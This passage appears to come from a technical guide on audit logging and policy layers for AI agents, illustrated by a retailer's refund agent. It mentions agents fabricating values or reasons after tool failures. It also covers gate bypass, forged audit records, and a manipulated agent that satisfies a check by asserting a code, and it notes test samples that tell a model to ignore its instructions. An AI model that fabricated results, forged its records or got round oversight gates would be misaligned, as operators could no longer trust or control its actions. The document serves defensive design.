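Step 3 is easy to get wrong because the operating system often keeps text written to a file in memory for a while before putting it on the disk. At that point the text would survive a crash of the program but not a power cut. For the text to survive a power cut, the layer must make the operating system write it to the disk and wait for confirmation. For it to survive the loss of the disk, the layer must wait until a second machine has stored a copy. *L3M* (2026) describes software for running agents that follows the same order, storing its records before anything they authorise leaves the process.

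A crash can fall into any of the four gaps between the steps:

| Crash between | What the layer finds after restarting | Has C-17 received the money? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | No record | No |
| 2 and 3 | Perhaps an intent record, perhaps nothing | No |
| 3 and 4 | An intent record without an outcome | No |
| 4 and 5 | An intent record without an outcome | Yes, if the provider accepted the request |

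After a crash in the last gap, the layer finds the same evidence as if the payment had never started. A crash during step 4 also leaves this evidence, whether or not the request was sent. The retailer can tell from the intent record that it has to check, but not what happened.

*KedgeFlow* (2026), which describes a control system for company agents, divides the time around step 4 into five shorter intervals in which a crash leaves the outcome unrecorded. The intervals come from reading the code, not from crash tests. In one of them, a record may show that a process had claimed a job but not yet sent it. That record doesn't prove that the request will never be sent, because a process that is slow rather than dead can still send it later. Before the retailer's layer takes over an unfinished refund, it has to make sure that the old process can no longer reach the payment service.

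A restart can also erase the record of an action. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) examines agents that recover by returning to a saved state. If the agent acted after the save, the rollback erases its internal record of the action but leaves the external effect in place, and the agent then repeats the action. The audit store must therefore stay outside anything that a rollback restores.

### Why the log and the payment can't change together

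Databases solve a similar problem with *write-ahead logging*. The database writes a description of each change to a log and forces the log to disk before it alters the table on disk. After a crash, it reads the log, finishes writing the changes from completed transactions and undoes the rest. The intent record copies this order, but a database controls both the log and the table, so it can check whether a change arrived and can repeat or reverse it without any outside effect. The retailer lacks that control, and repeating a payment would send the money twice.

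Reversing a payment has visible effects too. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (2026) mentions *sagas*, an established technique that splits long-running work into steps, each with a compensating action. To compensate for a doubled refund, the retailer would have to charge C-17's card €40. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026), a study of duplicate actions by agents, counts a duplicate even if someone later reverses it, because the action still happened.

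Another database technique, the *transactional outbox*, removes some of the gaps. In a single transaction, the layer reserves €40 of the order's €100 allowance, stores the intent record and adds the payment request to a table called the outbox. The database keeps all three changes or none, so a crash can't leave €40 reserved with no record of why. A separate program then reads the outbox, sends each request to the payment provider and marks it as sent. Every request goes out at least once, but if the program crashes after sending a request and before marking it, it sends the request again when it restarts. The agent also has to wait for this program before it can tell C-17 the result.

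Changing the order of the writes doesn't help. If the layer records the outcome before paying, a crash between the two steps leaves a record of a payment that never happened, and if it pays first, the crash leaves a payment with no recorded outcome. Engineers can connect two systems with *two-phase commit*, in which each system first confirms that it can complete its part and a coordinator then tells both to proceed. The payment provider would have to reserve money on the retailer's instruction and wait for the coordinator, which could take a long time if the coordinator crashed. Companies rarely offer this to outside customers.

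This problem does not arise when one database holds both the record and the effect. If the retailer issued store credit instead of card refunds, a single transaction could add €40 to C-17's balance and store the outcome. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) uses this approach and inserts each request's unique identifier in the same transaction as the effect. A second copy of the request gets the stored receipt, and a different request under the same identifier gets an error. If the reply is lost, the layer can look up the identifier to find out what happened.

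### Unknown outcomes and unique keys

Suppose the layer has asked the provider to pay €40 and has heard nothing for 30 seconds. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* distinguishes five possibilities: the provider may have acted before its answer was lost, or it may act later, only in part, more than once or not at all.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* proves that no method based only on looking can guarantee exactly one payment if a service may act late. This includes checking the provider's list of payments and trying again if the refund isn't there. The refund may be missing because the request got lost or because it is still waiting in the provider's queue. The list looks the same in both cases, so the layer has to make the same choice in both. If it sends the request again, C-17 gets €80 when the first request was still in the queue. If it doesn't, C-17 gets nothing when the first request was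 lost.

A *unique key*, which engineers usually call an idempotency key, removes the dilemma. The layer attaches the same key to every copy of a request. The provider acts at most once per key and returns the original result for later copies, so the delayed request has no effect if it arrives after the second copy. The layer can then keep sending the request until it gets an answer.

This works only if the provider honours the key. *Nexus* (2026) reports an experiment with a six-stage job in which the agent's process crashed just after an outside service had completed the third stage. Each setup ran six times. With no stored journal of progress, the restarted runs repeated 18 stages in total. With a journal that paused the job when a stage's result was unknown, nothing ran twice until the caller asked for a retry, but each retry then repeated one stage, for a total of six. A third setup labelled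 the service as safe to retry although it ignored keys, and this also produced six duplicates.

The policy layer must create the key, because a model that retries a call tends to write a new one, and the provider treats a new key as a new payment. *Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* reports that Rubicon found regenerated keys in 29 of 66 recoveries.

Some systems compute the key from the contents of the call. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) derives it from selected arguments and treats a repeat within 24 hours as the same request, unless the operator sets a different period. This catches duplicate requests from the model for the same refund. But if C-17 returns two identical €20 mugs from one order, the second refund is treated as a repeat and fails. A retry on the third day is treated as a new request, so the refund is paid again. The retailer does better to create a random key for each decision and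 store it in the intent record, where a restarted layer can find it. The retailer then has to rely on the €100 limit to handle a model that asks twice. It also needs to know how long the provider keeps its keys and settle unfinished refunds before they expire.

### Reconciliation

Every few minutes, a separate program can search for intent records that should have an outcome by now but don't, and look up each record's key with the provider.

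- If the provider reports a matching payment, the program stores an outcome record that says so and includes the payment number.
- If the provider confirms that it rejected the request and can no longer act on it, the program records a failure and releases the reserved €40.
- If the provider gives no clear answer, the program may resend the request with the same key, provided that the provider honours keys. Otherwise, the outcome stays "unknown" and a member of staff takes over.

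KedgeFlow is similarly strict and changes "unknown" to "committed" only on a matching observation. It treats any compensating action as a new action that needs its own permission. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) argues that leaving "unknown" as the final state is more honest than inventing a tidy history. While the outcome is unknown, the €40 stays reserved, which may block a legitimate refund on the same order but can't cause an overpayment.

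Operators can cause duplicates if they allow a retry before they know whether the original call completed. In *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (2026), an unresolved call raises an error and the run waits for an operator, who may declare the call abandoned and allow a retry. If the provider had already completed the call, the retry repeats its effect. The number of duplicates can't exceed the number of calls under way when the crash happened, so a gateway handling 12 refunds could pay at most 12 of them twice. The record also includes the operator's decision.

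### What recording costs

Shah and Kathrotia, citing Bindschaedler and colleagues, report that hash-chained action records take about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. Bindschaedler and colleagues measured 47.6 microseconds as the median time for the complete system to process one event. Plain logging in the same test took 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes, so the protection added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes.

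The slowest 1% of events took about 30 milliseconds because every hundredth event closes a batch and signs a summary of it, although a production system could do this in the background. These figures come from a Python prototype tested on one Apple computer with mostly artificial events. Shah and Kathrotia also measured their own records, and one for an action took 22.1 microseconds and 711 bytes.

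These measurements cover building a record and adding it to a store, but not waiting for a disk or a second machine to confirm it, and step 3 may well take longer than everything else combined. Even several milliseconds would be negligible compared with the model's response time. The records also need little storage. If the retailer handles 20,000 chats a day with two tool calls each, it stores 80,000 records a day, or about 41 megabytes at 512 bytes each, plus any longer text kept separately.

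### Hash chains and what they miss

A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the text produces a completely different fingerprint. In a *hash chain*, each record includes the fingerprint of the record before it:

```
hash(88213) = H( hash(88212) + contents of 88213 )
hash(88214) = H( hash(88213) + contents of 88214 )
```

If someone changes the €40 in record 88213 to €400, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in 88214. To hide the change, they would have to recompute every later fingerprint. Anyone who can rewrite the whole file can do that, so the chain only helps if somebody else holds a recent fingerprint or the writer signs the records with a key the attacker doesn't have. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* acknowledges that its own chain gives no protection against an attacker who controls the key.

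Nian and colleagues rank protection in four levels: none, a store that allows only additions, a hash chain, and signed records that an outsider can verify without trusting the original system. AEGIS reaches the highest level. But even a perfect chain leaves three kinds of falsehood undetected.

If a refund goes through the staff dashboard without crossing the gateway, no record of it enters the chain, so the chain has no gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues say their recorder doesn't guarantee completeness.

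**Deletions at the end of the log.** If someone deletes the last 200 records, the rest still form a valid chain. Bindschaedler and colleagues changed or deleted events at ten places in a log of 10,000, and the chain alone revealed the tampering at all but the final event, because no later record holds that event's fingerprint. Storing the latest fingerprint somewhere beyond the writer's control solves this. They use a public blockchain, at an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 events when storing one fingerprint per 100 events. This also exposes an operator who keeps two versions of the log and shows a different one to each party. For audits within one company, they consider a hash chain sufficient if it is kept on storage that can't be overwritten. The retailer could also email the latest fingerprint to its outside auditor every hour, so that at most the last hour of records could be deleted undetected.

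An attacker who takes over the gateway can record a €40 refund, pay €400 and sign the record correctly. The chain can't detect the false entry because it only shows whether an entry has changed since the gateway wrote it.

Chains also complicate deletion. When the retailer deletes records after its retention period, it has to keep enough of the old fingerprints to verify the remaining records, or accept that nobody can check the part of the chain before a certain date.

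### Comparing the records with the payments

To find missing and false records, the retailer needs a second source. Metere (2026), in *Architectural Obsolescence of Unhardened Agentic-AI Runtimes*, compares the changes that an agent actually made with the successful actions in its audit log. Metere names four ways in which they can diverge, shown here with the retailer's refunds:

| Divergence | Payment provider's list | Audit log |
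|---|---|---|
| Gate bypass | €40 refund on O-481 | Nothing |
| Audit forgery | Nothing | Successful refund on O-481 |
| Silent failure | Refund on O-481, in full or in part | Failed refund on O-481 |
| Wrong target | Refund on O-502 | Successful refund on O-481 |

The comparison counts how often each action-target pair appears on each side and reports any pair whose counts differ. It excludes records of failed actions, so a silent failure is reported the same way as a bypass, and an investigator has to look for a record of the failed action to tell them apart.

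Metere tested the idea on OpenClaw, a popular agent program, and on enclawed-oss, Metere's own version of OpenClaw with added security. In 1,600 samples, half of them adversarial, enclawed-oss caught every attack and raised no false alarms, while OpenClaw caught none. Metere concludes that programs like OpenClaw are obsolete.

The results support much less than that. Only the forgery samples used the comparison. The test program wrote 200 false records with no matching change, and the comparison found all 200, as it must if the subtraction works. The samples for the other three divergences were chat messages with suspicious text, such as a phrase telling the model to ignore its instructions or something shaped like a password. Text filters caught them, but Metere had generated the messages from the patterns those filters look for. In a further test with messages written by language models,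 the filters again caught everything that counted as an attack, but the test also counted any message the filters blocked as an attack. OpenClaw ran in a trial mode that sends nothing, so it could not make a change that its records failed to show. The study explains the comparison well but doesn't measure how often it would catch a real bypass.

Before the retailer can use the comparison, it must also match the unique key and the amount. Checking only the action and the target would let a €400 payment recorded as €40 on the same order pass. It would also make a bypass on one order and an unrelated forgery on another look like a single refund to the wrong target. Each night, the retailer can download the provider's list of refunds and compare it line by line with the outcome records. Refunds from the staff dashboard need their own records, or they will appear every night as bypasses. Refunds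 whose outcome is still unknown will also appear until someone resolves them.

Order look-ups don't change anything, so this comparison can't reveal a leak of C-18's orders, and Metere excludes such cases from the method. As the nearest substitute, the retailer can use the database's own query log to check that each query made through the gateway's account has a matching audit record.

### What Article 12 requires

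Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically but, as Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, doesn't prescribe hash chains or any other cryptographic protection. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

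The retailer's agent probably isn't high-risk, since the Act reserves that category for uses such as recruitment and access to essential services. The category also includes assessing a person's creditworthiness, so the retailer should expect Article 12 to apply if it later lets the agent decide which customers may pay in instalments.

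## Choosing what happens when the record cannot be written

Suppose the disk that holds the retailer's audit records is full when C-17 asks for the €40. Every rule permits the refund, but `handle` gets an error while waiting for a durable record and stops without paying. The retailer could choose a different response.

| Response | What happens to the refund | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress | The layer refuses it | C-17 waits for money the retailer owes |
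| Hold | It waits for the store to recover | The chat stalls, and the permission may lapse |
| Back up | It runs once a second store has confirmed the record | The second store may be weaker, and someone has to merge the two |
| Allow low-risk calls only | It runs if the retailer has ranked refunds as low-risk | A wrong ranking lets harmful calls run unrecorded |
| Continue | It runs without a record | Nobody can later show who authorised it |

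Designers of databases and operating systems faced this choice long before anyone built AI agents, and they settled on different answers.

### How older systems respond

Microsoft's database program SQL Server lets the administrator choose what happens when it can't write to its audit log. The reference page *CREATE SERVER AUDIT (Transact-SQL)* lists three settings. `CONTINUE` lets all work go on and loses the records. `FAIL_OPERATION` blocks only the actions that would need an audit record. `SHUTDOWN` stops the whole server. The default is `CONTINUE`, although Microsoft warns that it can allow unaudited activity.

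`FAIL_OPERATION` comes closest to the retailer's layer, but the `QUEUE_DELAY` setting can weaken it. This setting controls how long audit events may wait before the server has to process them, and the default is one second. An action can therefore finish before its record reaches the log, and a crash within that second can lose the record. To have the record written first, as the retailer wants, an administrator has to set the delay to 0.

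Kubernetes' *Auditing* also describes three modes for Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines. In `batch` mode, Kubernetes collects records in a buffer, sends them later and drops the surplus if the buffer overflows. In `blocking` mode, each response waits for its record. In `blocking-strict` mode, the request also fails if Kubernetes can't log its arrival. However, the sample policy in the same documentation turns off arrival records. If an administrator combined that policy with `blocking-strict`, the extra check would never stop a request, because Kubernetes wouldn't try to log its arrival.

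Vault, HashiCorp's program for storing passwords and keys, is stricter. Its *audit devices* are the files or network services that receive its records. According to HashiCorp's *Audit devices*, Vault doesn't respond to a request when none of the enabled devices can record it, because ignoring audit failures "opens an avenue for attack". A few requests bypass the audit system, including those that check Vault's health and those that seal it, which locks everyone out of its contents. An administrator can presumably still seal Vault when it can't write records. The retailer's switch for turning off the agent needs the same exemption.

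The most drastic response is to halt the whole computer. Windows does this when it can't log a security event, if the setting described in Microsoft's *Audit: Shut down system immediately if unable to log security audits* is on. Microsoft built the setting to meet old government certification criteria, which prohibit auditable events that the system can't log. It is off by default, and Microsoft warns that the sudden halt can damage data irreparably.

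### What security standards require

The US government's catalogue of security controls, NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, leaves most of the decision to each organisation. Control AU-5 requires an organisation to alert named people within a set time when audit logging fails, and to take any additional actions it has defined. NIST's examples include overwriting the oldest records, shutting the system down and stopping the production of records. An organisation may also decide to do nothing beyond the alert.

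Five optional enhancements go further:

1. Warn people before the log's storage fills up.
2. Send real-time alerts, within seconds, for chosen kinds of failure.
3. Reject or delay network traffic when it exceeds what the log can hold.
4. Shut down fully or partly, or run with reduced functions, unless another way of logging exists.
5. Provide another way of logging, which may cover only part of what the main log records.

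NIST sets minimum controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. CSF Tools' *AU-5* shows that the high-impact set adds only the first two enhancements and that no set includes the other three. An agency could therefore satisfy AU-5 at every level by raising an alarm and letting the system keep running.

The US Defense Department is stricter about SQL Server. Tenable's *SQL Server must shutdown immediately in the event of an audit failure*, a copy of an older rule, gives the reason for stopping, which is that a database that keeps working without its log allows actions that nobody can examine later. The rule for the 2016 edition, as reproduced by STIG Viewer (2024), requires a shutdown only if the need for availability doesn't outweigh the need for a complete audit trail. Under that rule, systems that put the trail first are expected to rank mostly below the department's most critical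 category, so the most critical systems are the least likely to stop.

The application's owner makes that choice, subject to approval by a senior official. In the version of the compliance test from STIG Viewer (2025), an inspector skips the test if the system's documentation puts availability first, and otherwise accepts only `SHUTDOWN`. A database set to `FAIL_OPERATION` would fail the inspection, although this setting also prevents unrecorded actions and leaves more of the system running. The retailer can use this narrower response, but its written plan for outages should also name the person who made the decision.

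### What the makers of agent tools promise

Two recent tools for controlling agents have rules for when logging fails. AegisAgent, which is unrelated to AEGIS, describes the more detailed rules. According to its *Fail-closed behavior guide*, when the gateway's queue of audit events is full, it denies any call that changes data or carries high risk but still allows low-risk reads. If the gateway decides on a call but can't write the decision to its database, it returns an error, which the agent's software treats as a denial, even for a read.

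The queue is held in memory, so free space in it doesn't show that a record will survive a crash. The database write is the more important check. The guide also claims that a test backs every row of its table of failures, but the tests it names cover subjects such as expired approvals and unknown tools, not a full audit queue or a failed audit write.

CapFence's *Fail-Closed Enforcement* describes a tool that blocks calls by default when its policy file is missing or its own code breaks. A failed audit write can also block the call, "depending on configuration", but the description doesn't give the default. Anyone who relies on CapFence to block unlogged calls has to find the setting and test it.

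The setting may not work even when someone has switched it on. Microsoft reports that Windows 7 and Windows Server 2008 R2 kept running when the disk with the audit log was full, although the administrator had set them to halt, because only a full log triggered the halt. It also reports that the same versions crashed when the log reached its maximum size, although the administrator had set them to archive it and continue. Filling a disk in an outage test would give the retailer better evidence that the setting works than reading the code would.

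### How often suppression would stop the agent

How much suppression disrupts service depends on how often the store fails. If a single store works 99.9% of the time, the agent can't act for about 8.8 of the 8,760 hours in a year. At 20,000 chats a day, spread evenly, this affects about 7,300 chats a year.

Suppose the retailer adds a second, equally reliable store and lets a call run once either store confirms the record. If the two fail independently, both are down for 0.001 × 0.001 of the time, which is about 32 seconds a year and affects seven chats.

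Real stores share some causes of failure. Let *u* be the fraction of time that each store is down, and *c* the share of that downtime that hits both at once. The layer then has nowhere to write for about this fraction of the year:

```
c × u  +  ((1 - c) × u)²
```

With *u* = 0.001 and *c* = 0.1, the total is about 53 minutes a year, or roughly 740 chats. Nearly all of it comes from the first term. Adding a third store with the same shared faults would reduce the total by at most 26 seconds, while lowering *c* to 0.01 would bring it below six minutes. The retailer should therefore focus on making the two stores different rather than adding more.

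Two audit devices can fail for the same reason, which is easy to overlook. Two disks of equal size that receive the same records fill up at the same time. HashiCorp's *event not processed by enough 'sink' nodes Error in Vault* attributes audit failures in every 1.15 version of Vault, and in many 1.16 and 1.17 versions, to a new event library. A second audit device may not help if both depend on that library. HashiCorp's *Best practices for audit logging* recommends at least two devices of different types, one of which forwards records to another system.

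The calculation also assumes that a broken store fails quickly and visibly. Vault needs only one device to succeed if the others return an error, but if one device hangs, Vault waits for it and every request hangs too. A second device is then another possible cause of an outage. If both stores have to respond, the agent is unavailable for about 17.5 hours a year, twice as long as with one store. The retailer's layer should therefore set a time limit for each store and treat any store that doesn't respond in time as failed.

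The same penalty applies if a record counts as durable only when it is on two machines and the retailer has only two. If the retailer has three machines and the record can be on any two of them, independent failures would stop the agent for about 95 seconds a year.

### Waiting and writing somewhere else

Many failures last only a moment, for example while a store restarts. Holding the refund for a few seconds barely affects C-17. Holding it for an hour is worse than refusing it, because C-17 may have left, a manager may have withdrawn the agent's permission, and the host may already have reported a timeout. If the layer paid after that, C-17 would receive a refund that the agent had said was refused, or receive it twice if staff had already paid it.

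A five-second limit would suit the retailer. When it expires, the layer cancels the held call before answering the agent. If the store recovers in time, the layer runs `decide` again because the totals may have changed during the wait.

The simplest backup store is a buffer in the gateway's own memory. It works well for a brief outage, but a crash erases it. In an example from Kubernetes, a server that handles 100 requests a second produces about 200 audit events a second. At that rate, the default buffer of 10,000 events would overflow after 50 seconds if the receiving service went down. The retailer writes less than one record a second on average, so the same buffer would last about three hours. A crash near the end of that time would lose almost 10,000 records of calls that had already run.

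A file on a separate disk is better, provided each call waits until its record is on that disk. A single disk is still a lower standard than copies on two machines, so the retailer might accept it for an hour and then start suppressing calls. NIST's fifth enhancement allows this kind of reduced backup as a short-term measure.

Administrators need to set up a backup audit device before an outage. HashiCorp's *Recover blocked audit devices* explains that they can't unblock Vault by adding another device once the log disk is full, because adding a device is itself a request, and Vault can't serve requests while the first device is blocked.

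HashiCorp notes that neither of two devices necessarily holds the complete record, so an auditor must combine both logs afterwards and use the request identifiers to remove duplicates. For the retailer's intent and outcome records, the auditor can do this by comparing the unique key together with the record type.

### Filling the log to stop the agent

If an agent halts when its log is full, anyone who can fill the log can stop it. Microsoft raises this objection to its own Windows setting that halts a machine when the security log is full, since an attacker can fill the log by flooding the machine with sign-in attempts. The setting turns a threat of *repudiation*, where people deny what they did, into a threat of denial of service.

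Because the retailer's layer records refusals as well as permitted calls, a malicious customer can fill the record store without getting a single refund approved. Suppose the retailer has set aside 10 gigabytes for records of 512 bytes each, enough for about 19.5 million records, or eight months of normal work. If the customer opens many chats and provokes 100 calls a second, the store fills in a little over two days.

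Overwriting the oldest records would keep the agent running, and SQL Server can do this by limiting how many old log files it keeps. But an attacker who has obtained improper refunds could then provoke millions of harmless calls until the records of those refunds are overwritten.

A better response is to give each customer a separate quota. For instance, the layer can limit each customer to 30 tool calls an hour and refuse the rest without writing a full record for each. It would instead write a single hourly entry, such as "C-17: 412 further calls refused". This departs from the rule of one record per decision, but an auditor can still see the flood and its source. AegisAgent's maker similarly says its own limits are meant to stop a runaway agent from overwhelming its audit trail.

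Quotas per customer don't stop an attacker with thousands of accounts, so the retailer should also reserve part of the store for refunds. Look-ups could then fill only their own share. Other programs shouldn't be able to use the space reserved for refunds either, and HashiCorp recommends a dedicated disk volume for this reason. An alert at 70% would give staff about 16 hours to react to the flood of 100 calls a second.

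One very large record can have the same effect as a flood. HashiCorp describes requests that list so many certificates that the audit entry exceeds the receiving log's size limit. The log rejects the entry, and Vault blocks even though the log is working. Order numbers and dates are short, so the retailer's layer can reject any call with an unusually long argument and record only the argument's length and first few characters.

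### When not acting does more harm

A delayed refund for a kettle is an annoyance, but suppose the retailer adds a third tool, `freeze_account`, which stops purchases from a customer's account, and C-17 reports that a thief is spending their store credit. If the layer suppresses the freeze because a disk is full, the thief keeps spending. An unrecorded freeze does little harm in comparison, since staff can see that the account is frozen and lift the freeze.

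The retailer can assign each tool to a *risk tier* that determines whether it may run during a logging outage. It should choose the tier by comparing the harm of acting without a record with the harm of not acting. `freeze_account` would go in a tier whose tools may run unrecorded, but only on the logged-in customer's own account. Otherwise, someone could fill the log and then freeze other people's accounts without leaving a trace.

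Tiers only work for situations that someone foresaw, so the retailer also needs an emergency override. SQL Server has one for servers that have shut down after an audit failure. As Microsoft's *SQL Server Audit (Database Engine)* explains, an administrator can restart the server in single-user mode, which admits only one user, and the server then treats `SHUTDOWN` as `CONTINUE` for that session. It also records the bypass in its error log, which is separate from the audit log that failed.

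The retailer can keep its override away from the agent. A member of staff can pay an urgent refund through the payment provider's web dashboard, under their own name, and a second person can review it once the log is back. The agent stays suppressed, so a manipulated model can't exploit the emergency. This wouldn't be practical in an outage of several days with hundreds of refunds, and the retailer would have to reopen `issue_refund` for a fixed period, with a lower cap and a named person responsible.

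Attackers can also exploit an override. An attacker who fills the log on purpose may then phone the support desk and plead for an urgent refund. Staff should therefore treat any override during an unexplained outage as suspicious, and the later review has to cover every override, not just a sample.

### Why order look-ups are not low-risk

AegisAgent lets low-risk reads continue when its audit queue is full. This is understandable because a read doesn't change the data, but `find_orders` shows someone's purchases to whoever is in the chat, and that disclosure can't be undone. Microsoft's example of an SQL Server audit records every read of a table called `SensitiveData`.

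An unrecorded look-up is in one respect harder for the retailer to deal with than an unrecorded refund. Staff can find the refund in the payment provider's list and ask for the money back, but that list doesn't include look-ups. If a fault in the layer showed C-18's orders to C-17 while the log was down, the retailer might never find out, and it couldn't tell C-18 what had leaked.

The retailer should therefore base the tiers on whether anyone could later discover the action from another source and whether they could undo it, rather than on whether the call changes data. `find_orders` fails both tests unless the database keeps its own query log. With that log, the retailer could let look-ups continue for a short time, although the log shows only which customer's orders the gateway read, not which rule allowed the read.

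The only low-risk reads are of public information, such as opening hours or the returns policy. The agent can keep answering questions about these while both of its tools are unavailable.

### When the outcome record is lost

Suppression can't help if the store fails after the provider has paid C-17. The intent record is safe, but the layer can't record that the payment succeeded.

Vault has the same gap. In one of HashiCorp's sample error messages, Vault has failed to log its response to a request for a new certificate. Vault may already have created the certificate by then, and withholding the response doesn't undo that. In Kubernetes, `blocking-strict` fails a request only if Kubernetes can't log its arrival, so it doesn't cover a failure to log the result.

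For look-ups, withholding the response does work. The model hasn't seen C-17's orders until the layer passes them on, so the layer can store the outcome first and discard the orders if it can't. The two tools therefore need different endings:

```
result = run(fixed, key=record.key)
saved = audit.try_both_stores(outcome(record.key, result))

if not saved and call.tool == "find_orders":
    return refuse(call)            # nobody has seen the orders

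if not saved:                      # the money may have gone
    alarm("outcome missing", record.key)
    pause("issue_refund")          # start no further refunds
return result
```

Here `try_both_stores` returns "true" once either store has made the record durable, and "false" when the time limit expires.

Because of the pause, only refunds already under way can end without an outcome record, and the reconciliation program can settle those later.

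The layer can also make this failure rarer by reserving space for the outcome when it stores the intent. SQL Server has a similar option that reserves the full size of an audit file in advance. The layer can then record the outcome even if the disk fills up during the payment, but a broken disk or a lost network connection can still prevent this.

### Reporting an outage when the log has failed

When the audit log is down, the layer has to report the failure through another channel. Vault writes such errors to a separate operational log, and HashiCorp suggests an automatic alert on the phrase "no audit backend succeeded in logging the response". Kubernetes counts the audit events it has dropped, and a monitoring program can read the count. AegisAgent's maker claims that when an audit write fails, the gateway reports itself as not ready, so that the surrounding system sends new calls to another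 copy.

All these signals depend on the failing program detecting its own problem. HashiCorp's *Blocked Audit Logging* describes how Vault can fail to do so. If someone deletes the file that Vault is writing to, Vault keeps the file open and continues to write new records to it, though nobody can find the file by name. Every write appears to succeed, so the suppression rule never triggers and Vault serves requests as usual.

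A program on another machine can catch this by sending a harmless test call through the gateway every minute and checking that the call's record reaches the store. If the record doesn't arrive, the program alerts the staff on duty by text message, which doesn't depend on the gateway, the store or the retailer's email. The alarm also works if the gateway has crashed.

When the store recovers, the log needs an entry that explains the gap. Windows writes one after an administrator has recovered the machine from an audit halt, and Tenable's *17.9.3 Ensure 'Audit Security State Change' is set to include 'Success'* gives its text, which warns that some auditable activity may have gone unrecorded. The retailer's entry can be more specific:

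```
record 91407  (outage)
  first failed write   2026-10-07 14:31:05
  first good write     2026-10-07 14:52:40
  cause                both audit disks full
  suppressed           at least 284 look-ups, 9 refunds
  outcome unknown      1 refund, key k-91c2d4
  overrides            1 refund by staff member 212, under review
```

The gateway keeps its counts of suppressed calls in memory, so they are minimums if it restarted during the outage. The start time may also be too late, because the store may have lost records before the first visible error. dc-tec's *Audit request and response failures*, a guide to such incidents in OpenBao (a program derived from Vault), tells operators to search the other logs from shortly before the failure counter first rose.

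### The retailer's decisions

The retailer writes its records to a main store and has a backup file on a separate disk. It holds every call for up to five seconds before it treats either one as failed, and it uses the backup alone for at most an hour. After that hour, the last column applies.

| Call or event | Only the backup works | Neither store works |
|---|---|---|
| A question about opening hours or the returns policy | Answer | Answer |
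| `find_orders` | Run, and release the orders once the backup has the outcome record | Suppress |
| `issue_refund` | Run once the backup has the intent record | Suppress; staff may pay urgent cases through the dashboard |
| `freeze_account`, if the retailer adds it | Run once the backup has the intent record | Run for the logged-in customer's own account, raise an alarm and review later |
| A call that the rules forbid | Block and record in the backup | Block and add to the count in memory |
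| A refund already sent, with no outcome record yet | Write the outcome to the backup | Pause new refunds and ask the provider later |
| Switching the agent off | Always works | Always works |

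## Telling the agent it was refused and settling unfinished work

When the layer refuses a call, the host still has to put text into the model's input where the tool's result would have gone. The model uses that text to choose its next step. After a badly worded refusal, it may repeat the call, tell C-17 that the money is on its way, or look for another way to pay.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool failed to return the value the user wanted, agents made up a value or invented a reason for withholding it in 10–25% of cases, depending on the prompt. The rate depended almost entirely on whether the tool's reply marked the call as failed, and adding one sentence that named a failure state cut the rate about tenfold. An empty result is therefore a poor way to tell an agent it was refused, because the model has to work out for itself that something went wrong.

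### What the reply should contain

From the reply, the agent should be able to tell whether anything ran, whether the cause is a lack of authority or a logging outage, whether a retry can help, and what it may do instead. When C-17 wants €180 back for the broken coffee machine, order O-530, the layer returns:

```
{
  "status": "refused",
  "ran": "nothing",
  "cause": "authority",
  "reason": "This agent may refund at most EUR 100 per order.",
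  "retry": "no",
  "allowed": ["offer EUR 100 now, with staff deciding on the rest",
              "hand the request to staff"],
  "record": 88240
}
```

When the audit store is down and C-17 wants €40 for the kettle, it returns:

```
{
  "status": "refused",
  "ran": "nothing",
  "cause": "outage",
  "reason": "The refund is permitted, but the system can't record it.",
  "retry": "after 15:10",
  "allowed": ["answer questions about the returns policy",
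              "hand the refund to staff"]
}
```

The outage reply has no record number because the layer couldn't store a record.

The `cause` field matters to the customer because an agent that received only the word "refused" might tell C-17 that the kettle doesn't qualify. C-17 is entitled to the €40 and can have it once the store recovers, whereas waiting will never let the agent pay €180. The layer has already waited five seconds for the store, so an immediate retry is pointless. The time in the reply is an estimate, since nobody knows when the disks will work again.

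When a refund's outcome is unknown, the reply should not say "nothing ran", because that could be false. The layer should return the status "unknown", tell the agent not to request the refund again, and say that staff will confirm the result.

A demonstration on the technology site HackerNoon uses Cedar to authorise calls made by the agent OpenClaw. When Cedar denies a call, the run continues, and the agent receives the reason and, where appropriate, hints about what might be allowed.

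### How much to explain

The retailer should assume that anything in a refusal can reach the customer, because the model may repeat it. A customer who learns about the €100 cap could claim €99 for a machine that works. But the retailer already accepts some such refunds, and honest customers benefit from a clear answer, so the refusal can include the cap. If the retailer also sends any customer with three refunds in a month to staff as a fraud check, explaining that rule would show a fraudster how to avoid the check by stopping at two. In that case, the retailer should tell the agent only that staff must decide, and can keep the full reason in the audit record.

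Hints carry a similar risk. A hint is safe if the agent can't meet the missing condition just by asserting it. "The customer must confirm on the account page" is safe because only the logged-in customer can press the button there, whereas a manipulated agent told "Refunds need the reason code FAULTY" can write FAULTY in its next call. Replies about protected data must still not differ according to facts the customer isn't allowed to see.

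### Detailed feedback against a bare denial

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, measured how much an explanation helps. LEANGUARD is a policy layer whose rules are programs in Lean, the proof-checking language that Agenra also uses. It takes the facts for each decision from the company's own systems and a history of earlier events, never from the conversation. Rules can permit an action, forbid it or add a requirement, and they can depend on earlier events. For example, a rule can require the agent to read an order before changing it. LEANGUARD blocks a call if no rule permits it, a rule forbids it, a requirement isn't met or a necessary fact is missing. Lean also checks a proof that the program's verdicts match the rules' mathematical meaning.

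The researchers wrote 45 rules for τ²-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service at a shop, an airline and a phone company. Five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, each attempted 278 tasks under three conditions: no guard, a guard that reported only that a denied call had not run, and a guard that also named the failed rules and added a hint, such as to ask the customer to confirm an exchange.

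| | No guard | Bare denial | Detailed feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |
| Calls stopped | none | 983 | 719 |
| Denied actions that later ran properly | none | 34 of 620 | 48 of 526 |

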